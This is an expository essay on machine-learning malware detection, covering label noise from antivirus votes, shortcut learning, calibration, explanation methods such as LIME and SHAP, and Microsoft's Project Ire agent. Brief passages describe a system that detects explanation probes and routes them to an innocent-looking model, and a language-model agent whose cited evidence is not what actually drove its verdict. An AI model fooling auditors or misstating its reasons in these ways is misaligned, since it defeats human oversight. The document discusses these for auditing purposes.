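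Security companies publish reports in which analysts take apart particular pieces of malware, name the family and list the files' fingerprints. Researchers can use these reports to test the vote. For *MOTIF*, Joyce and colleagues reviewed thousands of them and kept 644 that contained detailed technical analysis, which gave them 3,095 Windows files from 454 families. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did the same for Android, with 8,172 samples from 187 families.

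| Labelling method | Expert dataset | Share of its labels with the right family |
|---|---|---|
| AVClass | MOTIF | 46.8% |
| Majority vote | MOTIF | 62.1% |
| Kaspersky alone | AndroTruth | 44.8% |
| AVClass2 | AndroTruth | 57.5% |
| ClarAVy | AndroTruth | 62.9% |

Joyce and colleagues followed common practice and calculated the majority vote's accuracy without the 1,198 files for which no family had a majority. The vote named the right family for 1,178 of the remaining files and the wrong one for 719, so it was right for 62% of those files but only 38% of all 3,095. No way of counting the votes could have reached 100%, because the correct family was missing from 19% of the scan reports.

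Agreement between labelling tools does not guarantee that a label is correct. AVClass2 and ClarAVy both named a family for 7,243 of the AndroTruth samples, and for 1,838 of those (25%) they agreed on a name that the experts contradicted. Bai and colleagues call this "misleading consensus". The two tools take their input from the same engines, so they repeat the same mistakes.

These figures are error rates for family names. They do not measure how often the vote mistakes harmless software for malware, because both datasets contain only malware. Many of the errors are also mild, in that they would not change an operator's decision about whether to quarantine a file. For example, several tools assigned samples of the Godfather banking trojan to Cerberus, the family it descends from, and Kaspersky's engine often used the catch-all name "Agent".

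Joyce and colleagues note that MOTIF reflects what security companies consider important. Nearly a third of its samples come from attackers who pick specific targets, and the expert reports behind it seldom covered adware. Expert labels are therefore scarce for adware, where the definitions disagree most. Expert reports can also conflict. Bai and colleagues found one sample that a Kaspersky report called Youzicheng and an IBM report called Cookiethief. They could not tell which name was right, so they left the sample out.

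Most files will never have an expert label, but some labelling errors can be found without one. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021), in *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, use a fingerprint of each file's structure to group files that almost certainly belong to the same family, without needing to know which family it is. If a labelling tool has one name per family but gives files in the same group different names, some of those names are almost certainly wrong.

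The method's upper limit on the tool's accuracy is the share of files that have the most common name in their group, plus ε/m, where m is the number of files and ε is the largest number that might be in the wrong group. For example, if 80% of 10,000 files have their group's most common name and at most 100 files are in the wrong group, the tool's accuracy is at most 81%. A low limit shows that a tool is inaccurate, but a tool that gives a whole group the same wrong name can still have a high limit. Joyce and colleagues used the method to argue that AVClass's original test results may have been too favourable.

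### What a classifier learns from the vote

Bai and colleagues also measured how label errors affect trained models. They trained two Android malware family classifiers on labels from different sources and tested every trained version against the expert labels. Both classifiers reached about 97% accuracy when trained on expert labels, about 60% with ClarAVy's labels, about 55% with AVClass2's and about 44% with Kaspersky's.

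Labelling errors can harm a classifier more when they follow a pattern than when they are random, which weakens the defence that noisy labels cancel out over a large dataset. Bai and colleagues tested that defence by deliberately corrupting expert labels at the rate at which Kaspersky's labels conflicted with them, roughly 55%. When they replaced the correct family with a random wrong one, the classifiers still reached 81% and 90% accuracy. When they chose the wrong families to match the pattern of Kaspersky's actual errors, accuracy fell to 54% and 55%. With Kaspersky's real labels, it was about 45%.

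So the defence holds for random errors but not for the systematic ones that engines make. If analysts mislabel one family in a hundred different ways, the correct name may still be the most common one, and the model can learn it. But the model will also learn an engine's mistake if the engine always confuses the same two families. Part of the loss comes only from wrong family names, though, because the classifiers trained on engine labels still grouped related samples fairly well.

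The same thing can presumably happen with malicious and benign labels. Many programs are packed, meaning their code is compressed or encrypted until they run. Malware authors use packing to hide, but legitimate companies use it too. Raff and Nicholas report that engines can have a significantly higher false-positive rate on harmless packed files. A model trained on the engines' votes may learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. If the test labels come from the same engines, they contain the same mistake, and the evaluation counts the model's false positives as correct.

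Raff and Nicholas also cite Botacin and colleagues (2020), who found that detection rates vary by country, file type and malware type. A company in a country that the engines cover poorly may therefore get a model with the same gap.

Benign examples cause a different problem, because many researchers took theirs from the programs on a fresh installation of Windows. The resulting models learned to look for text such as "Microsoft Windows" and classified everything that didn't come from Microsoft as malware. Their test scores were high because the benign test files came from the same installation.

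In *MalDICT*, Joyce and colleagues argue that only antivirus engines can reasonably provide labels at this scale. That seems right for training, and the engines encode a great deal of human expertise. But the argument is a much weaker reason to test a model only against the engines' votes, because a few thousand files that people have examined, though too few to train on, are enough to reveal many of the vendors' habits that the model has learned.

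### Why leaving out hard files raises the score

Discarding files on which the engines disagree makes the remaining labels more reliable. It also removes the files that are hardest to classify, including harmless programs that look suspicious and malware that most engines miss. Raff and Nicholas point out that removing them artificially raises measured accuracy.

Leaving out disputed files can greatly lower the reported error rate. Suppose a hypothetical classifier is right about 99% of 9,000 clear files and 70% of 1,000 disputed ones. It makes 390 errors over all 10,000 files, or 3.9%. Without the disputed files, the same classifier makes 90 errors in 9,000, or 1%. In use it must still score disputed files, but its training included no examples from the region where malicious and harmless files are most alike.

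A high threshold also favours malware that is already widely recognised. In AndroTruth, at least 42 engines detected each Cookiethief sample, while no RelayNFC sample had more than 14 detections. If applied to these Android samples, EMBER's rule would keep all of Cookiethief and none of RelayNFC. Some samples of a third family, Gigabud, had no detections, so a rule based on votes would label them benign.

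Scores also rise when a tool that labels by voting is tested against labels made by voting. On a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards grouping files by family, AVClass scored 0.94 on Malheur, an older dataset with majority-vote labels, and 0.72 on MOTIF. Joyce and colleagues say the Malheur score was probably too high because AVClass works by voting, though they add that the dataset's age and small number of families may also have raised it.

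### Labels that change and malware that drifts

An engine's verdict on a file can change as vendors add signatures, withdraw mistaken detections and rename families. The study by Zhu and colleagues, as Raff and Nicholas summarise it, found that verdicts fluctuate and settle only after several months, and that engines make a fair number of false alarms on new files. It recommended a threshold of no more than 15 engines as a reasonable compromise. Waiting longer does not always help, because engines sometimes stop detecting old malware. Bai and colleagues report that when researchers rescanned Drebin, an Android dataset from the early 2010s, about 19% of the family labels differed from the originals.

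For *EMBER2024*, Joyce and colleagues collected a "challenge set" of 6,315 files that no engine detected at first but that later qualified as malicious. If they had labelled these files on the day of upload, they would have labelled them all benign. A vendor that retrains its model every day faces this problem because the newest files are the most useful for keeping up with attackers but have the least reliable labels.

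Drift is a change in the files themselves. New compilers and Windows updates gradually alter normal software, and malware changes faster because malware developers try to avoid detection. A model trained on last year's files becomes less accurate as both kinds of software change.

Splitting files randomly between training and test sets hides this, because versions of the same malware end up in both. The model can then score well by recognising files similar to those it trained on, some of which may be newer than the test files. Anderson and Roth avoided this by testing on files from the last two months of 2017 and training on earlier ones. The EMBER2024 training set covers 52 weeks, and its test set covers the following 12. The test set includes 75 malware families that have at least ten test files each and never appear in training.

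Splitting training and test data by date may still give the model some information from the future through the labels. In *EMBER2024*, a file from the last training week could be labelled benign only after a scan at least 30 days later, well into the test period. A model deployed on the first day of the test period could not have trained on that label. To reproduce real conditions, a tester would have to train the model on the verdicts available on the day of deployment and score it against the settled verdicts.

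The gap between training and use can be much longer than 12 weeks. In *MalDICT*, Joyce and colleagues trained a neural network to tag malware by behaviour, using files that a public archive had added before July 2018, and tested it on files added between then and April 2023. It scored 0.56 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed and wrong tags. The same type of network scored 0.85 at recognising packers, where they split the files without regard to date. They say the date split almost certainly caused the difference. The tasks also differed, so the comparison suggests a large effect but doesn't measure it.

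What an auditor can check depends on what the dataset's makers publish. EMBER2024 gives each file's first upload date, last scan date and the proportion of engines that detected it, so an auditor can try a stricter threshold. To try Kwon and colleagues' rule, the auditor would also need the engines' names. VirusTotal's terms restrict publishing those names, so the auditor would have to get the scan reports from VirusTotal. The dataset excludes files with one to four detections.

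### Better ways to specify the target

If the only labels are malicious and benign, adware and ransomware get the same label and all mistakes count as equally bad. One alternative is to train on ordered classes, such as benign, unwanted and malware, and set a penalty for each kind of error. Confusing neighbouring classes then carries a smaller penalty than confusing benign with malware. The table gives some hypothetical penalties.

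| True class | Verdict: benign | Verdict: unwanted | Verdict: malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Unwanted | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Malware | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose the model gives the file with 24 detections a 15% chance of being benign, 55% of being unwanted and 30% of being malware. To find the expected loss of a verdict, multiply each class's probability by the loss from giving that verdict to a file of that class, then add the results. This is 6.55 for "benign", 2.70 for "unwanted" and 3.15 for "malware", so "unwanted" is the best verdict. If the operator raises the loss for labelling malware "unwanted" from 8 to 12, the expected loss of "unwanted" rises to 3.90 and "malware" becomes the best verdict.

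An auditor could check whether the penalties assigned to errors match the operator's stated priorities, and whether each verdict carried the lowest penalty. With a single label, somebody still makes these trade-offs, but they are hidden in the choice of training files and threshold. Ordered classes still need good labels. The training labels for "unwanted" would probably still depend on a rule like that of Kwon and colleagues, and therefore on the words vendors choose.

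Another option is to replace the verdict with several tags that describe behaviour. Bálik and colleagues note that malware types overlap, since one program may scan a network like a worm and install other programs like a downloader. The behaviour part of *MalDICT* uses 75 tags to label 4.3 million malicious files, and one file can have several. Tags are easier to check than a verdict because an analyst can, for example, run a file in a contained environment and see whether it encrypts documents.

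Tagging malware by antivirus votes requires choosing how many votes a tag needs. Joyce and colleagues compared ClarAVy's tags with those in SOREL, a dataset of Windows malware with 11 behaviour tags. When a tag needed only one vote, 66% of ClarAVy's tags matched SOREL's, and it found 63% of SOREL's tags. When a tag needed five votes, 97% matched, but it found only 25%. At that setting, the absence of a "ransomware" tag is very weak evidence that a file isn't ransomware. SOREL's tags also come from antivirus results, so even the 97% partly measures agreement among engines. Every file in *MalDICT* is malicious, so a model trained on it can describe malware but can't determine whether a new file is harmless.

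Operators can also keep a single score and set separate thresholds for separate actions. If acting against a harmless file causes a loss of C and acting against a malicious one prevents a loss of B, acting is worthwhile when the probability of malware is above C / (C + B). Suppose a needless alert wastes 1 unit of an analyst's time and a justified one saves 20. The threshold for alerts is then 1/21, or about 5%. If isolating a clean server causes a loss of 200 and isolating an infected one prevents a loss of 50, the threshold for isolation is 80%.

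This works only if the scores are true probabilities, and training data can distort them badly. In *EMBER2024*, half the files in the training set are malicious. If only 1 in 10,000 of a company's files is malicious, and the files otherwise resemble the training data, a score of 0.8 from a model trained on the balanced set corresponds to a probability of about 0.04%. The developer can correct for this with a simple formula if someone has estimated how common malware is where the defender will run.

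An auditor can test the correction by having people examine a random sample of the files that the defender scored close to 0.8 over the past few months. About 80% of them should be malicious. If only 30% are, the defender has been isolating servers on much weaker evidence than the operator's costs justify.

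## Making a defender's verdict understandable

An auditor can show that a defender's scores are too high without learning why any one file got its score. To make individual verdicts understandable, developers can build an interpretable model, whose decision procedure a person can follow. They can also keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has decided. A third option is to have the defender write a report that cites evidence from the file. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what drove the verdict, and even a clear explanation can be unfaithful.

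### Models that people can read

The simplest interpretable model adds up weights. Suppose one starts at −4, adds 3 if part of a program looks random (a sign of packing), adds 2 if the program has no valid signature, and subtracts 1 if it contains debugging information. A packed, unsigned program without debugging information gets a total z of 1, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts to a score of 0.73. With a valid signature, the total would be −1 and the score 0.27. An analyst can work out exactly what would have changed the verdict.

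A linear model's weights are easy to misread. If nearly all the packed files in the training data are also unsigned, training can shift weight from one feature to the other with little effect on accuracy, so a small weight doesn't mean the feature is uninformative. A sum of weights also can't represent two features being more suspicious together than their separate weights imply, whereas a rule such as "if the file is packed and unsigned, it is malicious" can.

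Logic explained networks (LENs) are neural networks designed to produce such rules. Their inputs must be yes-or-no statements that a person understands, and training pushes the network to rely on few of them. To explain one verdict, a LEN joins the most relevant statements with "and". To explain a whole class, such as malware, it joins the most useful of these rules with "or". In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) trained LENs on EMBER, the dataset of Windows programs labelled by antivirus votes. They took the figures for opaque models from earlier publications.

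| Model | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque: many decision trees combined | 93.6% | 6.1% |
| Opaque: deep neural network | 95.0% | 4.8% |
| LEN with 10 features | 80.1% | 24.5% |
| LEN with 100 features | 92.1% | 9.0% |
| LEN with 1,000 features | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| LEN with all features | 87.0% | 11.8% |

The best LEN is less than three percentage points below the deep network. On a sample of 5,000 files, the LEN reached 87%, while an earlier method that learns logical descriptions of malware reached at most 72%. The best single decision tree was about as good as a LEN. None of these false-positive rates would be tolerable in ordinary use. Among a million almost entirely harmless files, a rate of 6.5% means about 65,000 false alarms, and 4.8% about 48,000. An operator would have to raise the threshold, and the table doesn't show which model would then be better.

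One of the LEN's rules flags a program that has a random-looking section, is not a shared library and has no debugging information. Another flags a program with a random-looking section and no signature. A security expert judged that all the example rules gave meaningful reasons. But legitimate companies also pack their software, and small ones may not sign it. The rules make this weakness visible, so an auditor can collect harmless programs that fit the second rule and count how many the defender flags.

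The table, however, gives the accuracy of the networks, which the rules only approximate. Anthony and colleagues measured how often the rules and networks agree, which they call fidelity, using 25,000 files and 5 to 30 features. The fullest set of rules predicted best but was too complex to read. Their own method keeps only rules whose precision (the share of their alarms that are right) exceeds a threshold, which it adjusts until accuracy stops improving. This gave shorter rules that matched the network better than the standard method's did. Nobody has yet shown short rules that match the 1,000-feature network.

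*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a different approach, XSEC. During training, XSEC learns ten typical patterns, called prototypes, for each class. It also learns a mask for each prototype, which selects the features used to compare a file with that prototype. To classify a new file, XSEC applies each mask, and a neural network converts the selected features into a list of numbers. The similarity between this list and the mask's prototype is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d is the distance between them and ε is a small constant. A final layer turns the similarities into probabilities.

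XSEC explains the verdict using the few best-matching prototypes of the winning class. It scores each feature by adding up the similarities of those prototypes whose masks include it. If two prototypes with similarities of 4 and 2 both use the number of scripts in a PDF, and only the first uses the number of pages, the script count scores 6 and the page count scores 4.

On five tasks, XSEC's accuracy was at most 2.6 percentage points below that of the best other network. This gap understates the difference operators would notice. In detecting malicious PDFs, XSEC's accuracy was less than one point below an ordinary neural network's, but its false-positive rate was seven times as high (0.70% versus 0.10%).

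The masks are informative because a feature that a mask excludes can't affect the match with that prototype. But XSEC doesn't explain how the features inside a mask combine, because that happens in an ordinary opaque network, and all of them get the same weight. The explanation also leaves out the weaker matches, which the final layer still uses.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME is a post-hoc method that explains an existing model's verdict on a single file. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps. LIME makes several hundred copies of the file's list of features and sets random entries in each copy to zero. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple weighted sum, g, to the model's scores, f. The fit minimises the total of π(f − g)² over all the copies, where π is larger for copies that resemble the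 original. The weights in g are the explanation. LIME assumes that a complicated model behaves roughly like a weighted sum for files close to this one.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the score is the payout. Suppose a model scores a file 0.1 with neither feature A nor feature B, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the score by 0.2 if A comes first and by 0.7 if it comes after B, so the method averages over both orders and gives A a contribution of 0.45.

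| Order | Rise from adding A | Rise from adding B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two averages add up to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is the sum, over every set S of other features, of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (v(S with i) − v(S)), where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. With 30 features there are about a billion possible sets, so SHAP, the usual software, tests a sample of them. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but chooses π so that the fitted weights estimate the Shapley values.

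For the same model and file, LIME's answer depends more on the choice of π. If all four versions of the file count equally, LIME also gives A 0.45 and B 0.35. If it ignores the version with neither feature, because that version is least like the original, it gives A 0.7 and B 0.6.

### What the numbers leave out

In the example, most of the rise occurs only when A and B are both present. Alone, A adds 0.2 and B adds 0.1. The remaining 0.5 comes from the combination, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them. A second model might output 0.1 with neither feature, 0.55 with A alone, 0.45 with B alone and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values are also 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B, though its features do not interact.

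With a threshold of 0.5, removing B makes the first model clear the file, because the score falls to 0.3, but the second model still flags it, because the score falls only to 0.55. So an analyst who knows both Shapley values and the threshold can't tell whether removing B would have changed the verdict. If understanding a verdict means being able to predict when the defender would have decided otherwise, the analyst doesn't yet understand it.

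The numbers also don't show why A matters. If A is packing, its value could be 0.45 whether the model relies on it because malware authors pack their files or because antivirus engines wrongly flagged harmless packed files in the training data.

Removing A from this file's features lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, a drop of 0.7, so 0.45 is not the effect of changing A either. Unpacking a real program also changes its size and much of its other content, so the new score might not be 0.2. A may also have nothing to do with any harm the program does and only be common in malware.

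The value for "neither feature" is also partly a matter of choice. Some programs have no signature, but every program has a size, so setting the size to zero means running the model on a file that can't exist. The model's output for that file then becomes part of the explanation.

### Tests of faithfulness and stability

Researchers should check whether these lists describe the model accurately before asking whether they help analysts decide. Warnecke and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDFs and one that finds vulnerabilities in source code. For each verdict, they removed the features that the explanation ranked highest and measured how quickly the score for the original verdict fell. The score should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful to the model.

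Each method's result is an area between 0 and 1 that summarises the fall, where lower is better. On average, SHAP scored 0.82, LIME 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.43. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, moves towards the real one in small steps, and adds up how strongly the model's score responds to each feature on the way. For the Android model that reads a program's raw instructions, removing the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest hardly affected the verdicts.

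The researchers also ran each method several times on the same input and measured how much the top ten features (the top 50 for raw instructions) overlapped between runs. An overlap of 1 means the lists are identical. Shreekumar and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026.

| Task | Study | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, listed features | Warnecke and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.26 |
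| Android malware, raw instructions | Warnecke and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Malicious PDFs | Warnecke and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Malicious PDFs | Shreekumar and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Windows malware families | Shreekumar and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Phishing websites | Shreekumar and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.77 |

An overlap of 0.12 means that an analyst who ran LIME twice on the same PDF would typically see about one feature in both top-ten lists. The lists differ because LIME generates altered copies of the file at random. Using more copies can reduce the variation but takes longer. Integrated gradients involves no sampling and gives the same list every time, but this consistency doesn't show that the list is correct.

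LIME and SHAP often fail completely on harmless files. Both explain a verdict by testing altered copies of the file, and they need some of those copies to get the opposite verdict. Warnecke and colleagues found that in one Android dataset a few suspicious features made an app malicious, while a great many ordinary ones made it benign, so deleting features seldom turned a benign app into a malicious one. Only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malicious. In one example, SHAP gave every feature a value of zero. An analyst who wants to know why a defender cleared a file that later turned out to be malware may well get an empty explanation.

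Integrated gradients did better on nearly all these tests, but it needs access to the model's internal parameters, which the vendor has but its customers and outside auditors usually don't. To get round this, Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute models on the original's verdicts and explained the substitutes instead. The substitutes' top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 0.7 for Android apps and 0.55 for PDFs. They consider this approach better than LIME or SHAP, though it assumes that the auditor can submit as many files as necessary.

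An auditor should also consider that the vendor might cheat. The copies that LIME and SHAP create don't look like real files, and Warnecke and colleagues cite research showing that a system can detect them and send them to a different, innocent-looking model. The explanation then describes that model, while the original still judges real files.

Even a good removal test can miss an important feature. Suppose a model flags any file that has feature A or feature B, and a file has both. Removing A doesn't change the verdict, even though A alone would be enough to produce it. Shreekumar and colleagues therefore also tested keeping the top features while randomising the rest, and moving the top features into a file of another class. XSEC did best on three of the five tasks when they kept the top features, but a method that hides one feature at a time did best when they randomised those features.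 Keeping the top features shows whether they are sufficient for the verdict, while randomising them shows whether they are necessary, so neither method is more faithful overall.

### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Explanations have been more clearly useful for finding faults in whole models, such as reliance on shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a particular dataset but has little to do with the task. Warnecke and colleagues found that the PDF detector relied on the number of scripts, which makes sense because malicious PDFs often contain them. But it also relied on features that hardly relate to security, such as the number of US letter-sized boxes. They found such features in all four systems.

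In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) used a tool called Trustee to look for shortcuts in opaque models. Trustee trains a decision tree to copy a model's verdicts rather than the true labels, then keeps the branches that cover the most cases. It repeats this process and selects the tree that agrees best with the others. Someone who knows networks then reads that tree.

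One of the models distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic with nearly perfect accuracy. A decision tree that used three bytes of each recording reproduced all the model's verdicts, but those bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. The recordings of ordinary traffic began with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so byte 49 was part of a hardware address in one group and a protocol number in the other.

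When Jacobs and colleagues changed those three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic, the model's accuracy stayed the same, so it did not depend on them. It could rely on other header bytes, and it did no better than a coin toss only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The tree had perfect fidelity, meaning it always gave the model's answer, but it did not describe how the model reached that answer. The tree still led the researchers to the fault, since they went on to test the rest of the header.

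Jacobs and colleagues also examined a model that detected Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. The full tree had 899 nodes, too many to read, but its top branches showed that the model recognised the attack by the size of the server's largest response. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between responses identified the attacks almost as well. All the attacks in the training data had kept their connections open. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after stealing data, and the model detected none of them.

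A third model relied on "time to live", a counter in each packet that falls by one at every router. In the training data, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the model could tell them apart by the counter. It scored 0.999 out of 1 on its own test data but averaged 0.28 on traffic from a university campus, where it missed all 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

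The researchers studied a few models that they could reproduce, and they warn against treating these as representative. But later work has found the same fault. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed features that were important to classifiers of encrypted traffic but would not be valid in deployment. This improved performance in new settings by up to three times.

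XSEC's case study again involves the time-to-live counter. Shreekumar and colleagues show that XSEC relies on the counter's minimum value, which was 31 in most of the harmless flows and usually higher in attacks. They say an analyst can check this explanation against the data, and that the pattern is specific to this dataset. The explanation is probably faithful, but the model would probably fail on a network with a different layout, and only somebody who knows networks would see that from the explanation.

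### Explaining a defender that takes actions

A reinforcement-learning agent is harder to explain than a classifier because it chooses each action partly for what that action makes possible later. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent built to defend a manufacturing plant's simulated network of 13 machines. On each machine, the agent could inspect processes, stop malicious ones, restore an earlier state or set up a decoy. It received four bits about each machine, which encoded whether an attacker had scanned it and what access the attacker had gained.

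Foley and colleagues used a simulation with two attackers. One knew the network's layout and went almost straight for the most important server, and the other explored. They first drew diagrams of each attacker's early moves, then trained a specialist agent to defend against each. To choose between the agents, they wrote a rule that anyone can read. If an attacker scans two different machines in the first four steps, it is the explorer. The rule was right in all 1,000 test episodes. A learned controller from earlier work never recognised the explorer in four steps.

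Foley and colleagues explained the specialists with SHAP and by withholding one type of information at a time. The two methods broadly agreed. The specialist against the explorer averaged a reward of about −18 with full information, −45 without scan information and −781 without information on the attacker's access. Rewards were zero at best, so withholding the access information hurt performance by far the most. They conclude that the agents "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts".

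The results show only that the agent's actions depend heavily on where the attacker has access. This is reassuring, because an agent that exploited a flaw in the reward might have ignored that information. But the results don't show what the agent would do with it in a new situation. The best specialist against the direct attacker averaged −13 against that attacker but −270 against the explorer. The ranking of features doesn't reveal this failure, which Foley and colleagues found by testing the agent against the explorer.

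The hand-written rule's limits are easier to see. It assumes only two attackers, and a reader can tell that an intruder who scans one machine, waits until the fifth step and then explores would face the wrong specialist.

### Project Ire's written evidence

A language-model agent can present evidence in words that an analyst would use. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that reverse engineers a software file, working out what its code does from the finished program, with no information about the file's origin or purpose.

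1. Triage. Automated tools identify the file's type and structure and the parts that deserve attention.
2. Control-flow reconstruction. Analysis tools build a graph of the program, showing which pieces of code can lead to which others. The graph guides the rest of the work.
3. Evidence chain. The language model examines the program function by function, calling decompilers (tools that turn machine code back into something readable) and other software. It adds each finding to a log.
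4. Validation. A validator compares the claims in the draft report with the log and with statements from Microsoft's human experts. The system then issues its report and a verdict of malicious or benign.

One published report on a program that disables antivirus software identifies a function that records the names of security programs, such as "avp.exe", and another that shuts down any running program whose name contains a given piece of text. An analyst can check these claims by opening the file at those points. The report also suggests that a third function might be there to obstruct analysis, but the validator marked this claim as unsupported. Microsoft later corrected the problem by changing the decompiler's rules. Errors in the chain can therefore come from the tools as well as from the language model.

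Microsoft ran two tests. In one, the malicious files were Windows drivers from a public database of drivers that attackers use to get past security controls, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Project Ire classified 90% of the files correctly. Its precision was 0.98, its recall (the share of malicious files it flagged) was 0.83, and it flagged 2% of the benign drivers. Drivers from Windows Update may differ from the others in ways unrelated to malice, so this test was probably easier than ordinary use. Going by its description, the database could also include legitimate drivers with security flaws, which most definitions of malware exclude.

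The other test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts. Precision was 0.89, recall 0.26 and the false-positive rate 4%. These figures imply that about 55% of the files were malicious, so Project Ire flagged about 570 of roughly 2,200 malicious files and missed about 1,630. It wrongly flagged about 70 of the 1,800 harmless ones.

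The precision of 0.89 depends on that unusual mixture of files. If only 1% of files were malicious and the other rates stayed the same, precision would be 0.0026/(0.0026 + 0.0396), or about 6%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, cite this base-rate problem as a long-known pitfall in intrusion detection. It matters less if Project Ire works only on files queued for expert review, where malware may be that common. There it could confirm about a quarter of the malware early and leave the rest to people.

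Microsoft reports that the system was the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to make a case strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular malware sample from an advanced attacker. It is unclear whether the system is in regular use. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still said the system "will ship as Binary Analyzer" within the company's Defender organisation, and it gave no results from live use.

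### Evidence for a verdict and its cause

Evidence can justify a verdict without having caused it. Suppose a language model classifies a file as malicious because it contains a name that appeared in malware reports in the model's training data. The model then examines the code, finds a function that shuts down antivirus programs, and cites that function in its report. The report is accurate and justifies blocking the file, but the model had already reached its verdict based on the name. If the next attacker leaves the name out, the same model might clear an equally harmful program.

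An analyst deciding whether to quarantine a file hardly needs to know what actually caused the defender's verdict. Checkable evidence about the program is better than a list of Shapley values, which describe the model, because the analyst can confirm the evidence without trusting the defender. The cause matters a great deal when someone is deciding whether to let the defender act alone on future files, because it determines which files the defender will get wrong.

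Developers could test what caused a verdict much as others test LIME. They could disable the function that the report cites, leave the rest of the program unchanged and run the analysis again. They could also remove the name and keep the function. If only the second change alters the verdict, the report has misstated the reason. A single run wouldn't be enough, because language models can give different answers to the same input, and a program may contain several independent signs that it is malicious. Microsoft's announcement reports no such test. The company's validator compares the claims with the evidence log. This comparison can show that a claim is supported, but not that it drove the verdict.

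Checking a report's claims also cannot reveal what the report left out. This matters most when the verdict is benign, because that verdict rests on finding nothing harmful. Project Ire missed roughly 1,630 malicious files. A report on one of them could accurately describe dozens of harmless functions and omit the one that steals passwords. An analyst who checked every statement would find them all correct and might still release the malware.

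## Whether explanations help security operators

The usual argument for explaining a defender's verdicts has three premises: operators distrust tools they can't see into, explanations make those tools understandable, and people who understand a tool make better decisions with it. Any of these can be false even if the others are true. An analyst may like an explanation but not trust the defender, trust the defender without understanding it, or understand a verdict and still release a file that steals passwords. Researchers can learn what analysts like and trust by interviewing them, but they need cases with known answers to test whether analysts decide correctly.

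### Distrust of opaque tools

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 practitioners about rule-based and machine-learning security tools. Seven were managers and only two were analysts. Thirteen complained that machine-learning tools were hard to use, partly because nobody could tell why a tool had raised an alert. One manager compared such an alert to a car's "check engine" light, which leaves the driver to find out what is wrong.

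Participants complained about opacity, but it was probably not their main complaint. They said that customers quickly discard tools that raise too many false alarms, so some of the distrust that researchers attribute to opacity may be distrust of tools that are often wrong. Participants also did not always find rules easier to read. When a complicated rule raises an alert, one manager's staff usually ask whoever wrote it.

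*An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of six US Navy analysts who used two tools on a cyber range, an isolated test network with simulated users. A commercial tool scored files from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious), and a government tool called Situ scored network traffic by how unusual it was. The researchers attacked the network for 75 minutes per tool while the analysts recorded what they thought was malicious. On average, 57% of an analyst's conclusions were wrong with Situ and 28% were wrong with the commercial tool.

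The researchers had explained Situ's scores beforehand, but only one analyst later claimed to understand them. That analyst had the lowest error rate with Situ (43%) and the highest with the file scanner (67%), but one person's results are too little to show whether understanding helped. When asked whether they would use Situ at work, the analysts made only positive comments, even though they all had error rates of at least 43% with it.

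One Navy analyst distrusted the file scanner because it reported 100% confidence in every verdict. Oesch and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how the tool worked. The suspicion seems reasonable, though, because a confidence score that never changes gives no information about a particular file.

Analysts can also trust a tool enough to ignore its explanations. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) studied a working team of 11 analysts who already had a classifier for PDFs and document macros. The researchers added a SHAP chart of each file's most influential features and logged who opened it. Over 79 days the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the old explanation in 2 of 9 cases before the change and the new one in 2 of 8 afterwards.

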